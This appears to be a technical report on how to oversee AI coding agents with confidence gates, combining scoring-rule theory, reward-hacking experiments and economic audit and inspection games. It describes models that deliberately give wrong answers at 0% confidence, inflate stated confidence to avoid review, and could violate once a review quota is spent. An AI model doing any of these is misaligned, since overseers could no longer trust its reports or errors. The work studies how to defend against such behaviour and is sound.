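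### A reward for the true probability

A proper scoring rule is a reward for stated confidence that is highest on average when the model states the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score. Let c be the stated confidence and p the true chance that the answer is right. The reward is −(1 − c)² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong, so the average is

−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p).

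Only the first term on the right depends on c, and it reaches its maximum of zero when c = p. Suppose a patch has a 60% chance of working. Stating 60% earns an average reward of −0.24 and stating 90% earns −0.33, so training favours stating the true probability.

The second term becomes a problem when training can change the answer as well as the confidence. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and lowest at p = 0.5, so the Brier score favors answers that are certain to be right or certain to be wrong. An agent can guarantee failure by submitting an empty patch, state 0% confidence and get the maximum score of zero, while an honest attempt at the same bug gets −0.24.

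Damani and colleagues solve this by adding the Brier score to the ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer. An honest attempt then earns

p − p(1 − p) = p²

on average. This rises with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its true probability. The deliberately wrong answer still earns zero, and any honest attempt with some chance of success now earns more.

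In their experiment, this combined reward cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, with accuracy almost unchanged at 62.1%. AUROC, which matters more for a gate, rose from 0.50 to 0.69. Most of the calibration gain came from the reward, not the instruction to reason about uncertainty. Adding that instruction to the model trained only for correctness lowered its calibration error only to 0.34, while removing it from the model trained with the combined reward raised the error only to 0.09. The gain carried over only partly to other tasks. On the six unfamiliar datasets, calibration error was 0.21, about half the original model's but seven times the error on the training task.

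### When deliberate mistakes earn more

The weights in the combined reward matter. If the Brier score has weight k, an honest attempt earns

p − k × p(1 − p)

on average, compared with zero for a deliberate error stated at 0%. With k = 2 this becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. For a bug that the agent would fix 40% of the time, honest effort earns −0.08. Training then favours giving up on every bug that the agent would probably fail to fix.

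Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They ask for three properties:

- f rises with c and g falls, so confidence pays when the answer is right and costs when it is wrong.
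- For any p, the average reward is highest at c = p.
- The average reward for an honest report rises with p, so a better answer always earns more.

They prove that a reward has all three if there is a function h(c), negative everywhere, such that

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c = h(c),

and if f is at least as large as g at the lowest confidence. The primes stand for rates of change. The equation makes the gain from slightly higher confidence when right exactly balance the loss when wrong at c = p. It also means that the gap between f and g only grows as confidence rises, which is why the last condition needs checking only at the bottom. For the weighted Brier reward, f is 1 − k at zero confidence and g is 0, so the condition holds only if k is at most 1. A logarithmic score fails at any weight, because the penalty for a right answer stated near 0% has no limit. Developers can still use one if they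 keep stated confidence away from 0% and 100% and choose a small enough weight.

The group tested these predictions on three small open models. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, Qwen 2.5 3B, after training with each of five rewards. The first three columns come from the question-answering task with missing paragraphs, and the last two from the hardest parts of two mathematics datasets.

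| Reward | Questions, easy | Questions, medium | Questions, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness plus log score, k = 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
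| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With k = 2, the model lost 16% of its right answers on the easy questions and 54% on the hard ones, which fits the prediction that it would give up where it was likely to fail. Some models trained with hackable rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. On DeepMath, the k = 2 model stopped answering any questions correctly, but on BigMath the same reward did almost no harm, even on questions the model usually got wrong. The theory shows when giving up earns a higher reward, but it can't predict whether a model will learn to do it during training.

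Rewards that meet the conditions can fail in other ways. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, for example, lowered accuracy on the hard DeepMath questions from 41.9% to 29.2%. Under all the strict rewards in the study, reporting the true probability is the best strategy, but they differ in how heavily they penalise small errors in each direction. The hybrid penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. The trained models generally erred in the direction that was penalised less, so a company that loses more from a missed error than from a needless review could choose a reward that penalises overconfidence more.

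A model that gives up in this way can be very well calibrated, because it states 0% and is always wrong. The gate would send all of these patches to an engineer, who would confirm that the low scores were accurate. The company would think it had an honest agent facing difficult bugs, and it would pay for reviews of patches that the agent could have written correctly.

### Putting the threshold in the prompt

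Gates with different thresholds can use the same confidence score. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts a coding system, which can accept a less certain patch because later tests will catch errors, with an assistant for blind users, which can act only on answers that are very likely right. Another approach uses no score and instead tells the model the threshold and trains it to answer only when its confidence is higher.

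Kalai and colleagues proposed a scoring rule with a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns (p − t)/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t. A wrong answer loses three points at t = 0.75 and nine at t = 0.9.

Earlier researchers trained a model on this rule with varying thresholds and found that it behaved the same way at all of them. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to how GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, normalizes rewards. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. At a threshold of t = 0.5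 the rewards are 1 and −1, and at t = 0.9 they are 1 and −9. Both pairs become 1 and −1 after normalization, so the larger penalty has no effect. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve the difference, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues left out the division, which turns the second pair into 5 and −5. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds during training, because the largest penalties made training unstable. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a four-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had clearly learned to respond to the threshold, though its accuracy was still below the 90% requested.

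The shortfall was much larger on some tasks. On one set of obscure factual questions, accuracy averaged 0.38 below the thresholds tested, and a model with 30 billion parameters did little better. The larger model beat one trained with Damani and colleagues' reward on a combined measure of right answers and errors, 0.261 to 0.236, but the ranking reversed at the smaller size.

If the software company used this method, an abstention would send the bug to an engineer. That treats "I can't tell" as a request for review, but in the clinical audits described earlier, "indeterminate" can be the correct verdict. Even so, sending every such verdict to a person took no extra reviewing time on that benchmark. When Chatrath and colleagues did this, an average of 48.9% of cases went to review, compared with 53.0% for a gate on confidence alone.

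### What a bonus for passing does

All the rewards above assume that the model gains nothing from a high score except through the score's accuracy. A gate can add a separate gain. Suppose the company grades every patch and uses the Brier score, but adds a fixed bonus B whenever stated confidence reaches the threshold t. The bonus might stand for a speed target that reviewed patches miss. The average reward is now

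−(c − p)² − p(1 − p), plus B if c ≥ t.

An agent whose patch has p below t has two sensible options. It can state p and forgo the bonus, or state exactly t, which collects the bonus at a cost of (t − p)². Going above t would add cost for no further gain. Stating t earns more when (t − p)² < B, or equivalently when

p > t − √B.

With t = 0.8 and B = 0.04, the square root of B is 0.2, so the model states a confidence of 0.8 for every patch with p between 0.6 and 0.8. At p = 0.7, exaggerating loses 0.01 of reward and gains 0.04. A threshold of 0.8 is right when an error takes five times as much of the company's time as a review. If the patches are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, 70% of them work on average, and letting them through takes the company half an hour more per patch than reviewing them would.

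The small bonus has a large effect because the Brier penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration. A very small exaggeration is barely penalized, so any positive bonus leads the model to exaggerate at least on patches just below the threshold. The company can shrink the affected range by giving more weight to the accuracy of confidence, but halving the range takes four times the weight. The reward for right answers has to grow by the same factor, or the model can gain by making deliberate mistakes. A steeper penalty for overconfidence also shrinks the range. By the same calculation, Tan and colleagues' hybrid score narrows it to between about 0.66 and 0.8, but that score lowered accuracy on DeepMath.

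If the company knew B exactly, it could raise the threshold to compensate. With a gate at 1.0 and the same bonus, the model would gain from claiming 100% only on patches with p above 0.8. Raising the threshold works only when the bonus is the same for every patch. In the payoff model of the previous section, passing is worth 1 − p, which is larger for worse patches. At t = 0.8, that gain exceeds the Brier penalty for every patch below the threshold, even at p = 0, so all of them would pass.

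The calculation also predicts that scores will pile up at the threshold and leave a gap just below it, which the company could check for. But rounding could also cause a pile. He et al. found that the model trained with Damani et al.'s reward stated only multiples of 0.1, although its prompt allowed finer values, and honest scores rounded this way would also pile up at 0.8. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that encourages the model to spread its scores out instead of using round numbers, which would make a suspicious pile easier to notice.

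### Why high scores need grades too

The bonus calculation assumed that someone grades every patch. With a real gate, nobody grades the patches above the threshold. A scoring rule needs those grades because it compares a stated probability with an outcome. If a patch scored 0.9 goes straight into use, the company doesn't know whether to give the reward for a correct patch or the one for an incorrect patch.

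Filling in the missing outcome for unreviewed patches brings back the problems of the previous section. With k = 1, the combined reward pays p² for an honest report. If the company counts every unreviewed patch as right, the agent earns the full 1 by claiming 100%, whatever the patch's quality, while an honest report on a patch with p = 0.6 earns only 0.36. If the company instead pays nothing for unreviewed patches, the agent does best to keep its score just under the threshold. For a patch with p = 0.9, a score slightly below 0.8 earns about 0.80, while an honest 0.9 earns nothing.

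Grades below the threshold still keep the scores there calibrated, and some of that calibration may carry over to higher scores. The partial improvement on unfamiliar datasets in Damani and colleagues' experiment makes this plausible. But if the model does give a false 0.9, the reward cannot correct it, and training may even reinforce it.

The company can fix this by grading a random sample of the high-scoring patches and giving each graded patch extra weight. If it grades one in ten, it can multiply those rewards by ten and give the rest zero. The average reward for any patch is then the same as if the company had graded all of them, so an honest score again earns the highest average reward. However, the rewards are noisier because they are ten times as large and arrive a tenth as often. How many patches the company must grade is a separate question.

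### Taking the signal from a separate estimator

The company could also replace the agent's stated confidence with a separately trained estimator. The estimator's loss depends only on the accuracy of its predictions, so its own training does not reward passing the gate. Damani and colleagues compared such estimators with stated confidence. The table shows AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. In each pair of columns, the first gives the score on the training task and the second gives the average over other tasks.

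| Confidence signal | Question answering | Other tasks | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, trained with the combined reward | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Linear probe on the model's activations | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

No signal was best on every task. The separate classifier was clearly better in mathematics but lost most of its advantage over chance on unfamiliar tasks, where trained stated confidence declined less. The classifier also required a second model as large as the first. The average token probability had the best ranking on question answering despite a calibration error of 0.36, which rescaling could have reduced. The probe did much worse than the one in Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, so a company can't assume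 that internal activations will provide a good signal.

An estimator trained on past patches also becomes outdated as the agent changes. To keep it accurate, the company needs to grade new patches, including ones the estimator scores highly. If the agent's reward ignores the estimator's score, the agent's changes should not particularly favor patches that the estimator scores too highly.

That protection disappears once a high score earns a reward, whether directly or through credit for passing the gate. Training then favours any change in the agent's patches that raises the estimator's score, even if the code is no better. For example, an estimator that reads text can respond to confident comments or a familiar coding style, and training can reinforce those features. A probe may be harder to mislead through wording alone, but reinforcement learning also changes the activations it reads.

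*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models on coding problems and rewarded them for certainty, measured by how concentrated their token probabilities were. This helped early in training, but certainty then rose for right and wrong solutions alike. The gap between the two narrowed, so certainty became a worse guide to which solutions worked. A model trained on correctness kept a stronger link between certainty and correctness. The models rewarded for certainty never stated a confidence figure, so a company can't avoid inflated confidence merely by computing it from token probabilities instead of asking the model for it.

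*Know When to Explore* (2025) reports that a certainty signal in the reward was prone to hacking in early experiments. To stop the model from producing extreme probabilities, the researchers rescaled certainty within each group of answers to the same question, so that raising every score equally brings no gain. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that training a model to make its own predictions less spread out, a common approach, is useful only if confidence already tracks correctness. Even then, it may eventually lead to overconfidence and worse reasoning.

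### No experiment with a live gate

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model while a confidence gate decided which of its outputs were graded. Studies of gates generally use finished models. In *System Switch* (2026), for example, fast decision models passed their least confident choices to a slower reasoning model. This worked better than sending choices to the slower model at random only when the fast model's confidence was informative, which it wasn't for the two most accurate models without task-specific training. The study shows that accuracy alone doesn't make a model suitable for a gate, but it didn't test how a gate would change a model during training.

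The evidence that a gate inflates confidence is therefore indirect. The closest evidence comes from the coding experiment in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, which rewarded certainty on every output and gave no separate reward for correct answers. A gate still supplies real grades for the outputs it sends to review, which could make inflation weaker. But giving full credit to unreviewed work could make it stronger, because the worst outputs gain the most from avoiding review, whereas the experiment rewarded certainty on good and bad answers alike. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one with a gate and one with grades for every output, and then grade all the high-confidence outputs of both.

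## Which outputs should be reviewed if the model responds to the rule?

A gate sends engineers the patches that look most likely to be wrong. This uses their time well as long as the scores don't change in response to the gate. Economists have studied cases where reports do change in response to how they are used since the 1970s, because lenders, insurers and tax authorities rely on reports from people who know more than the institutions do and can learn how their reports affect them. Economists' usual answer is to check the claims that people would gain from making falsely. For a confidence gate, those are often the high-confidence outputs.

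### Checking the claims that pay

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies two people who share an uncertain income, such as the owner of a firm and an investor. Only the owner sees the profits. The investor can check them without error, but each check costs money. The two agree in advance how much the owner will pay and when the investor will check.

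If the payment made without a check depended on what the owner claimed, the owner would always make the claim with the lowest payment, so it has to be a fixed sum. The owner must also pay less than that sum when there is a check, even counting the cost of the check, or the owner would never ask for one. Townsend proves that, under these conditions, the best agreement calls for a check when profits are below some level, and only then.

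An ordinary loan works this way. If the owner owes 100 and pays 100, the lender doesn't need to know whether the firm made 110 or 500. If the owner claims the firm made only 60 and can't repay in full, the lender checks, because an owner whose firm made more could gain by saying the same thing.

That result covers agreements in which a given claim is either always checked or never checked. Townsend also shows that random checks can do better. Suppose profits are either high or low and the lender checks every low claim. An owner who falsely claims low profits is certain to lose everything, so lying is much worse than telling the truth. The lender can therefore save money by skipping a few checks without making the lie worthwhile.

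Taxpayers can gain by falsely declaring a low income. In *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, Reinganum and Wilde (1985) study a rule under which the tax authority audits everyone who declares less than a cutoff and nobody who declares more. They find that this rule does at least as well as auditing every taxpayer with the same probability. When taxes and fines are lump sums, it is the cheapest way to get truthful reports.

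*The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 Caltech magazine article, points out that the people audited under this rule have no reason to lie. The audits bring in no extra money, but the authority has to carry them out, because otherwise people with high incomes would declare low ones. The authority therefore needs commitment, the ability to fix an audit rate in advance and keep to it even when it expects no violations.

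In *Samurai Accountant* (1987), Border and Sobel let the authority choose its audit rates and the payments due before and after an audit. In the efficient schemes, audits are random, the audit rate falls as wealth rises, and people can get a rebate after an audit. This is compatible with Reinganum and Wilde's result, which counts against using one random rate for everyone, because Border and Sobel's rate depends on the report. Border doubted that lawmakers would ever pay taxpayers for honesty, according to the Caltech article. A company, however, can easily give a model extra reward when a review confirms a high score.

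### The gate exempts the favourable claim

In the payoff model that gives unreviewed work full credit, a high confidence score spares a doubtful patch from a review that would probably lower its reward. The model that wrote the patch therefore gains by falsely reporting high confidence, and the gate lets the patch through unchecked.

| Setting | Claim that pays if false | Claim the rule checks |
|---|---|---|
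| Loan | Profits too low to repay | Profits too low to repay |
| Insurance | A large loss | A large loss |
| Income tax with a cutoff | A low income | A low income |
| Confidence gate | High confidence | Low confidence |

The last row holds only where review leaves the model worse off. If the model gets credit for the engineer's corrections, it gains by reporting low confidence, and reviewing those outputs won't deter it from doing so, because the gain comes from the review.

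### How often to check each claim

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, derive an audit rate for each possible report. In their model, each person has a true type, reports a type and receives a payoff that depends on the report. An audit always exposes a lie and brings a penalty. If a report pays w, the penalty is F and the audit rate is a, a false report earns w − aF on average. To hold that return down to u, the authority needs an audit rate of

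a = (w − u)/F.

It can leave reports that pay less than u unaudited.

Suppose the coding agent marks each patch as low, medium or high confidence and earns 0.2, 0.6 or 1.0 for it. If a review shows that the mark is false, the agent loses 2. With u = 0.2, the formula gives these rates:

| Stated confidence | Payoff | Audit rate | Average return to a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
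| Medium | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.2 |
| High | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 |

A strict gate has the opposite pattern. It reviews every patch marked low and none marked high.

At these rates, an agent with a low-confidence patch earns 0.2 whether it lies or tells the truth, so the company would set the rates slightly higher so that honesty earns more. Such ties matter to Das and colleagues because they assume that people choose whichever of their best responses is worst for the authority. In one of their examples, the authority's payoff is 0.25 at an audit rate of exactly one quarter and nearly 1.9 just above it.

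Preventing every lie can be too expensive, because honest claims get audited too. If most people truly belong to the type that is paid the most, the authority may do better to let everyone claim it. A company whose agent is nearly always right could likewise tolerate some false claims of high confidence.

The company might also set audit rates adaptively, after seeing how many patches carry each mark. Das and colleagues prove that this has no benefit when each audit has a fixed cost and the penalty grows proportionally no faster than the payoff, so that a report with five times the payoff of another carries at most five times the penalty. A constant penalty of 2 meets this condition.

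The proof also assumes that the authority knows how common each type is and that no single person can noticeably change the overall mix of reports. Training resembles this situation when it rewards each patch separately, but not when it adds up rewards over many patches, because one policy produces all the reports and could learn to shift the mix.

When the number of reviews is fixed, each false claim can make the others less likely to be checked. Suppose the company can review only 20 of 100 patches. If the agent marks all of them high, each has at most a 20% chance of review. A false high mark then earns 1.0 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 on average, at least as much as an honest medium mark. Das and colleagues show that below a certain budget, which is 20 reviews in this example, no way of allocating the reviews can rule out the agent marking every patch high.

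### Audits as a price on faking

The agent modeled above could only lie or tell the truth, but a real agent can also earn a high score by writing a better patch. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) includes this choice. In its model, an institution accepts applicants who score above a bar, and an applicant who falls short can either improve or fake improvement. An audit adds an expected penalty for faking, equal to the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss.

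In their example, getting caught leaves an applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. The applicant can earn a credential (a loss of 0.6), inflate their income (0.3) or inflate their assets (0.2). An audit rate of 5% adds an expected loss of 0.1 to each fake, for totals of 0.4 and 0.3, so the applicant inflates their assets. A rate of 40% adds 0.8, for totals of 1.1 and 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

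A lower rate would have been enough. Without audits, inflating assets saves 0.4 compared with earning the credential, and a 20% audit rate cancels that saving. For income, 15% is enough.

A coding agent might similarly raise its score either by fixing the bug or by adding confident comments. The company could stop using comments as evidence, but it would lose whatever they reveal about honest patches. Audits could let it keep using the comments even though they are easy to fake. If the agent can't fix the bug and gains nothing by faking confidence, it is left with an honest low score, which is what the company needs.

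Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also prove that more auditing is not always better when audits sometimes flag honest applicants. Suppose half the applicants are qualified and the rest can pass only by faking. Faking lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.2, acceptance raises it by 1, and getting caught again lowers it by 2. An audit flags an honest applicant a tenth as often as a faker. Just below an audit rate of 40%, all the unqualified applicants fake, and the institution makes the right decision in 68% of cases. At 40% they stop faking, and accuracy jumps to 98%. If the institution audits everyone, accuracy falls to 95%, because the extra audits deter nobody else and flag more honest applicants.

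The jump is sharp because all the fakers in this example have the same amount to lose. When some have less to lose than others, the best uniform audit rate may deter only part of the group, so some remaining exaggeration doesn't mean that the audits have failed. Just as audits can wrongly flag honest applicants, engineers can reject sound patches marked high-confidence. If the agent loses reward each time, training can teach it to understate its confidence.

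### Doubtful outputs still need repair

A defender of the gate can reply that its main purpose is to fix mistakes. A tax audit that confirms a low income is useful only for keeping the threat of audits credible, whereas an engineer who reviews a doubtful patch can repair it. If the confidence scores are honest, the gate sends engineers to the patches where their time is most useful.

Correction repairs the output under review, and deterrence changes how the model produces later ones. Either effect can occur without the other. In *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) found that face-to-face audits generally improved taxpayers' later compliance, while audits by mail sometimes reduced it. Deterrence can also be worth more than correction. Alm, Jackson and McKee cite a study of US data from 1977 to 1986 in which every dollar raised by audits came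 with six more dollars of revenue.

Both kinds of review take up the same engineers' limited time. Suppose the agent writes 100 patches a day: 30 with low confidence, of which 40% are right, 30 with medium confidence, of which 80% are right, and 40 with high confidence, of which 97.5% are right. At an hour per review, reviewing all the low-confidence patches takes 30 hours. The audit rates above require about 22 more reviews, six of medium-confidence patches and 16 of high-confidence ones. The table compares the total hours per day, counting four hours for each missed error.

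| Review rule and the agent's response | Reviews | Errors missed | Total cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate alone, honest scores | 30 | 7 | 58 |
| Gate alone, every patch marked high | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| Gate plus 22 audits, honest scores | 52 | 5.4 | 73.6 |
| 30 reviews in all, 22 of them audits, honest scores | 30 | 18.6 | 104.4 |

The first row is the best outcome, but the agent has an incentive to move the company to the second. Adding 22 audits to the original 30 hours of review saves 26.4 hours compared with the second row. If the audits instead come out of those 30 hours, engineers find 1.6 errors in the 22 audits, compared with the 13.2 they would have found by reviewing low-confidence patches. The scores stay honest, but the company can review only eight low-confidence patches and ends up slightly worse off than if every score were inflated. These numbers are invented, and deterrence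 would look even worse if inflated scores still carried some information about errors.

When a company repairs whatever its audits catch, extra audits let it fix more of the exaggeration that continues. But preventing a false claim is worth less if an audit would have had a good chance of catching it anyway. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that accounting for these repairs can therefore raise or lower the best audit rate.

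How the company judges its engineers also matters. Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2012), in *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*, note that under the rule that deters best, auditors never catch anyone. If the tax authority rewards auditors for the evasion they find, they have a reason to audit reports above the cutoff instead. Engineers whose managers count the errors they find would have a similar reason to skip the high-scoring patches and go back to reviewing the doubtful ones.

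The harm from such incentives may be modest. Di Porto and colleagues studied Italian labour-tax audits and could not reject the hypothesis that auditors were trying to catch as many cheaters as possible. They estimated that switching to a deterrence rule would raise revenue by only about 5%, partly because the agency already collected more than 80% of the maximum it could collect. That estimate depends on their model of how firms and auditors behave.

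### Where the comparison with taxpayers weakens

In the audit models, a check reveals whether a report is true, but reviewing one patch reveals only whether the patch works, and a patch with a 40% chance of being right may well work. Suppose the agent loses 2 whenever a reviewed patch marked high is wrong. For a 40% patch, the average penalty per review is then 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 instead of 2, so the audit rate has to rise from 0.4 to 0.67 to keep the return to a false claim at 0.2.

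Smaller exaggerations are even harder to deter. A patch that is 80% likely to be correct but marked high loses only 0.4 on average when an engineer reviews it. If the company reviews every such patch, the false claim still earns 0.6, as much as an honest medium claim can earn. Honest high claims also incur the penalty one time in 40. Das and colleagues leave noisy checks like these as an open problem. A proper scoring rule works with such checks, but only if high scores bring no extra payoff.

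A model may also lack an accurate estimate of its own p, whereas a taxpayer knows their income. In the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the agents' estimates barely separated working patches from failed ones. A high score on a broken patch may therefore reflect a lack of information rather than misreporting, and no penalty can make an agent reveal information it doesn't have. Penalties could still train it to lower its scores overall, but that wouldn't make the scores better at ranking working patches above broken ones. There may be more to gain where a model's internal state contains better information than its stated confidence, as Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest.

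A taxpayer can respond to an audit rate they have only heard about, but a model that doesn't know the rule responds only to the rewards it receives in training. Announcing audits without carrying them out therefore has no effect on it. The formula for audit rates can still describe the model's average reward, but the model must receive enough actual penalties during training to learn from them. After training, engineers who review high-scoring patches can repair errors and estimate how many remain, but they can't deter a model that doesn't know about the reviews unless they use their verdicts in further training.

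## How often must an inspector look, and does a harsher penalty help?

The audit rates in the previous section deter false claims only if the company keeps to them. Inspection games describe what happens if an inspector instead decides each time whether to inspect. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, dates the first serious work on these games to the early 1960s, when the US arms-control agency commissioned studies of treaty inspections.

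### A game with no resting point

The simplest version has two players. An inspectee complies or violates, and at the same time an inspector decides whether to look. For the software company, a violation could be the agent marking a doubtful patch as high-confidence, and an inspection would be an engineer reviewing a high-scoring patch.

Suppose that when a violation goes uninspected, the inspectee gains 1 and the inspector loses 20. An inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, but it exposes any violation and prevents the loss of 20. A caught violator ends up 9 worse off than if they had complied. Each cell of the table gives the inspector's payoff first and the inspectee's second.

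| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector looks | −1, 0 | −1, −9 |
| Inspector doesn't look | 0, 0 | −20, 1 |

In every cell, one player would rather have done something else. If the inspector never looks, the inspectee violates. If the inspectee always violates, the inspector looks every time. The inspectee then complies, so the inspector stops looking, and the cycle starts again.

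The only equilibrium has both players choosing at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing. If the inspector looks with probability p, a violation earns (1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 on average. This is zero, the same as for complying, when p is 10%. If the inspectee violates with probability q, not looking loses the inspector 20q on average. This equals the cost of looking when q is 5%. In general,

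inspection rate = gain / (gain + penalty),

violation rate = inspection cost / loss from an undetected violation.

The second formula is the gate's threshold rule in another form, so an inspector who follows that rule case by case will tolerate a violation rate of up to 5%.

### The paradox of penalties

If the penalty rises from 9 to 19, the inspection rate halves to 1/20, or 5%, but the violation rate stays at 5% because the penalty doesn't appear in its formula. Undetected violations therefore rise slightly, from 4.5% to 4.75% of all cases. The inspector's average loss stays at 1.

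The political scientist George Tsebelis drew this conclusion in 1990 in *Penalty has no impact on crime*. He had earlier criticised the mistake he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which is to treat an opponent who reacts to you as a fixed risk, like the weather. In the game, a harsher penalty reduces inspections, not violations. Someone who assumes that the 10% inspection rate is fixed will miss this and expect fewer violations. To reduce violations, an authority would have to make inspections cheaper or make inspectors care more about what they miss.

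One objection is that inspectors may be slow to react. If they keep looking 10% of the time after the penalty rises to 19, violators lose 1 per violation on average and have good reason to stop. But at the original rates inspectors catch only about five violators in 1,000 cases, so they would need hundreds of cases to see clearly that violations had stopped, even if they had stopped completely.

The paradox holds even if people don't choose at random with finely tuned odds. Suppose many inspectees have different amounts to gain, and each one violates if the expected gain outweighs the expected penalty. The inspector is still willing to vary the inspection rate only when 5% of cases are violations, so the rate settles where 5% of the inspectees find violating worthwhile. A harsher penalty again lowers the inspection rate that keeps violations at 5%.

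The result depends on who receives the penalty. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks on Munich's public transport, the fine goes to the transport association that pays the inspectors. The equilibrium inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine, and the rate of fare dodging is the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a check costing €1.50, raising the fine from €30 to €60 would cut inspections from 10% to 5% and fare dodging from 5% to 2.5%. The harsher penalty reduces violations because the association earns more from each catch.

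In that equilibrium, fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. Munich's treasurer complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half of that cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors, and that passengers differ from one another more than they do in the model.

Laboratory experiments support half of the paradox. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarises tests by Rauhut and by Nosenzo and colleagues. Higher penalties led inspectors to look less often, as predicted, but the penalties also affected violators more than the equilibrium allows. People seem to respond to what they could lose, even where the theory implies that the other side's reaction should cancel the effect.

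### An inspector who commits

Suppose the inspector can commit to checking 11% of cases. A violation then earns 0.89 − 0.99 = −0.10 on average, so the inspectee complies. The inspector loses an average of 0.11 per case instead of 1. Inspections are barely more frequent than in the original equilibrium, but violations fall from 5% to zero.

Commitment also changes what a harsher penalty does. With a penalty of 19, any inspection rate above 5% deters violations, so the inspector can cut almost half the inspections without increasing violations. A harsher penalty can therefore replace some inspections, but only if the inspection rate stays above that threshold.

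Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, call it inspector leadership when the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves that in games like this one the inspector should commit to the same inspection rate as in the original equilibrium. The inspectee then complies but earns the same as before, so only the inspector gains. At exactly 10% the inspectee does equally well by complying or violating, but the inspector could make complying strictly better by looking very slightly more often. Inspectees can't gain the same advantage by committing first, because they can't openly announce that they will break the rules.

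Commitment is harder to sustain when inspections can run out. Von Stengel studies an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections for a longer period and an inspectee who sees each one happen. Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use in ten days, the inspectee wants to commit one violation, and the inspectee's payoffs are as above. The inspector does best to inspect on each of the first nine days with probability 1/19 and on the last day with probability 10/19. The inspectee complies until the inspection has happened, then violates safely if any days remain, which has probability 9/19. A coding agent that could see when the day's review quota had run out would have the same opportunity.

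One of von Stengel's results is more encouraging for a company that can't see the errors it misses. If the penalty is proportional to the gain from each violation, the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so the inspector can follow it without knowing that number.

Avenhaus extends inspector leadership, in which the inspector commits to a strategy and announces it first, to inspections that sometimes accuse the innocent. In his arms-control model, full compliance is not an equilibrium when the inspector only chooses whether to use such a test. It becomes one if the inspector always inspects and credibly announces how sensitive the test will be. The inspector's best choice is the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters violations.

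In von Stengel's example, an inspector commits to an inspection probability by using a roulette wheel whose odds others can verify. A company can make a similar commitment by writing a random draw into the code that routes patches. The main risk is that the company will cut the audit budget, because audits that work find few false claims and so look like an easy way to save money.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

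Agarwal and colleagues let both sides of the game learn. One language model, the solver, answers a question, and another, the auditor, decides whether to check the answer. The solver gets r_A if the auditor leaves it alone or finds nothing wrong, and r_M if the auditor catches it misbehaving. It also gains Ω from misbehaving, whether or not the auditor catches it. This stands for whatever in ordinary training favours a plausible wrong answer. The auditor gets r_catch for a catch, loses r_fp for a false alarm and pays r_audit for every check. In equilibrium,

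audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M),

rate of good behaviour = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp).

The numbers used above fit these formulas. With Ω = 1 and a difference of 10 between r_A and r_M, the audit rate is 10%. With r_catch = 20, r_audit = 1 and no loss from false alarms, the solver behaves well 95% of the time.

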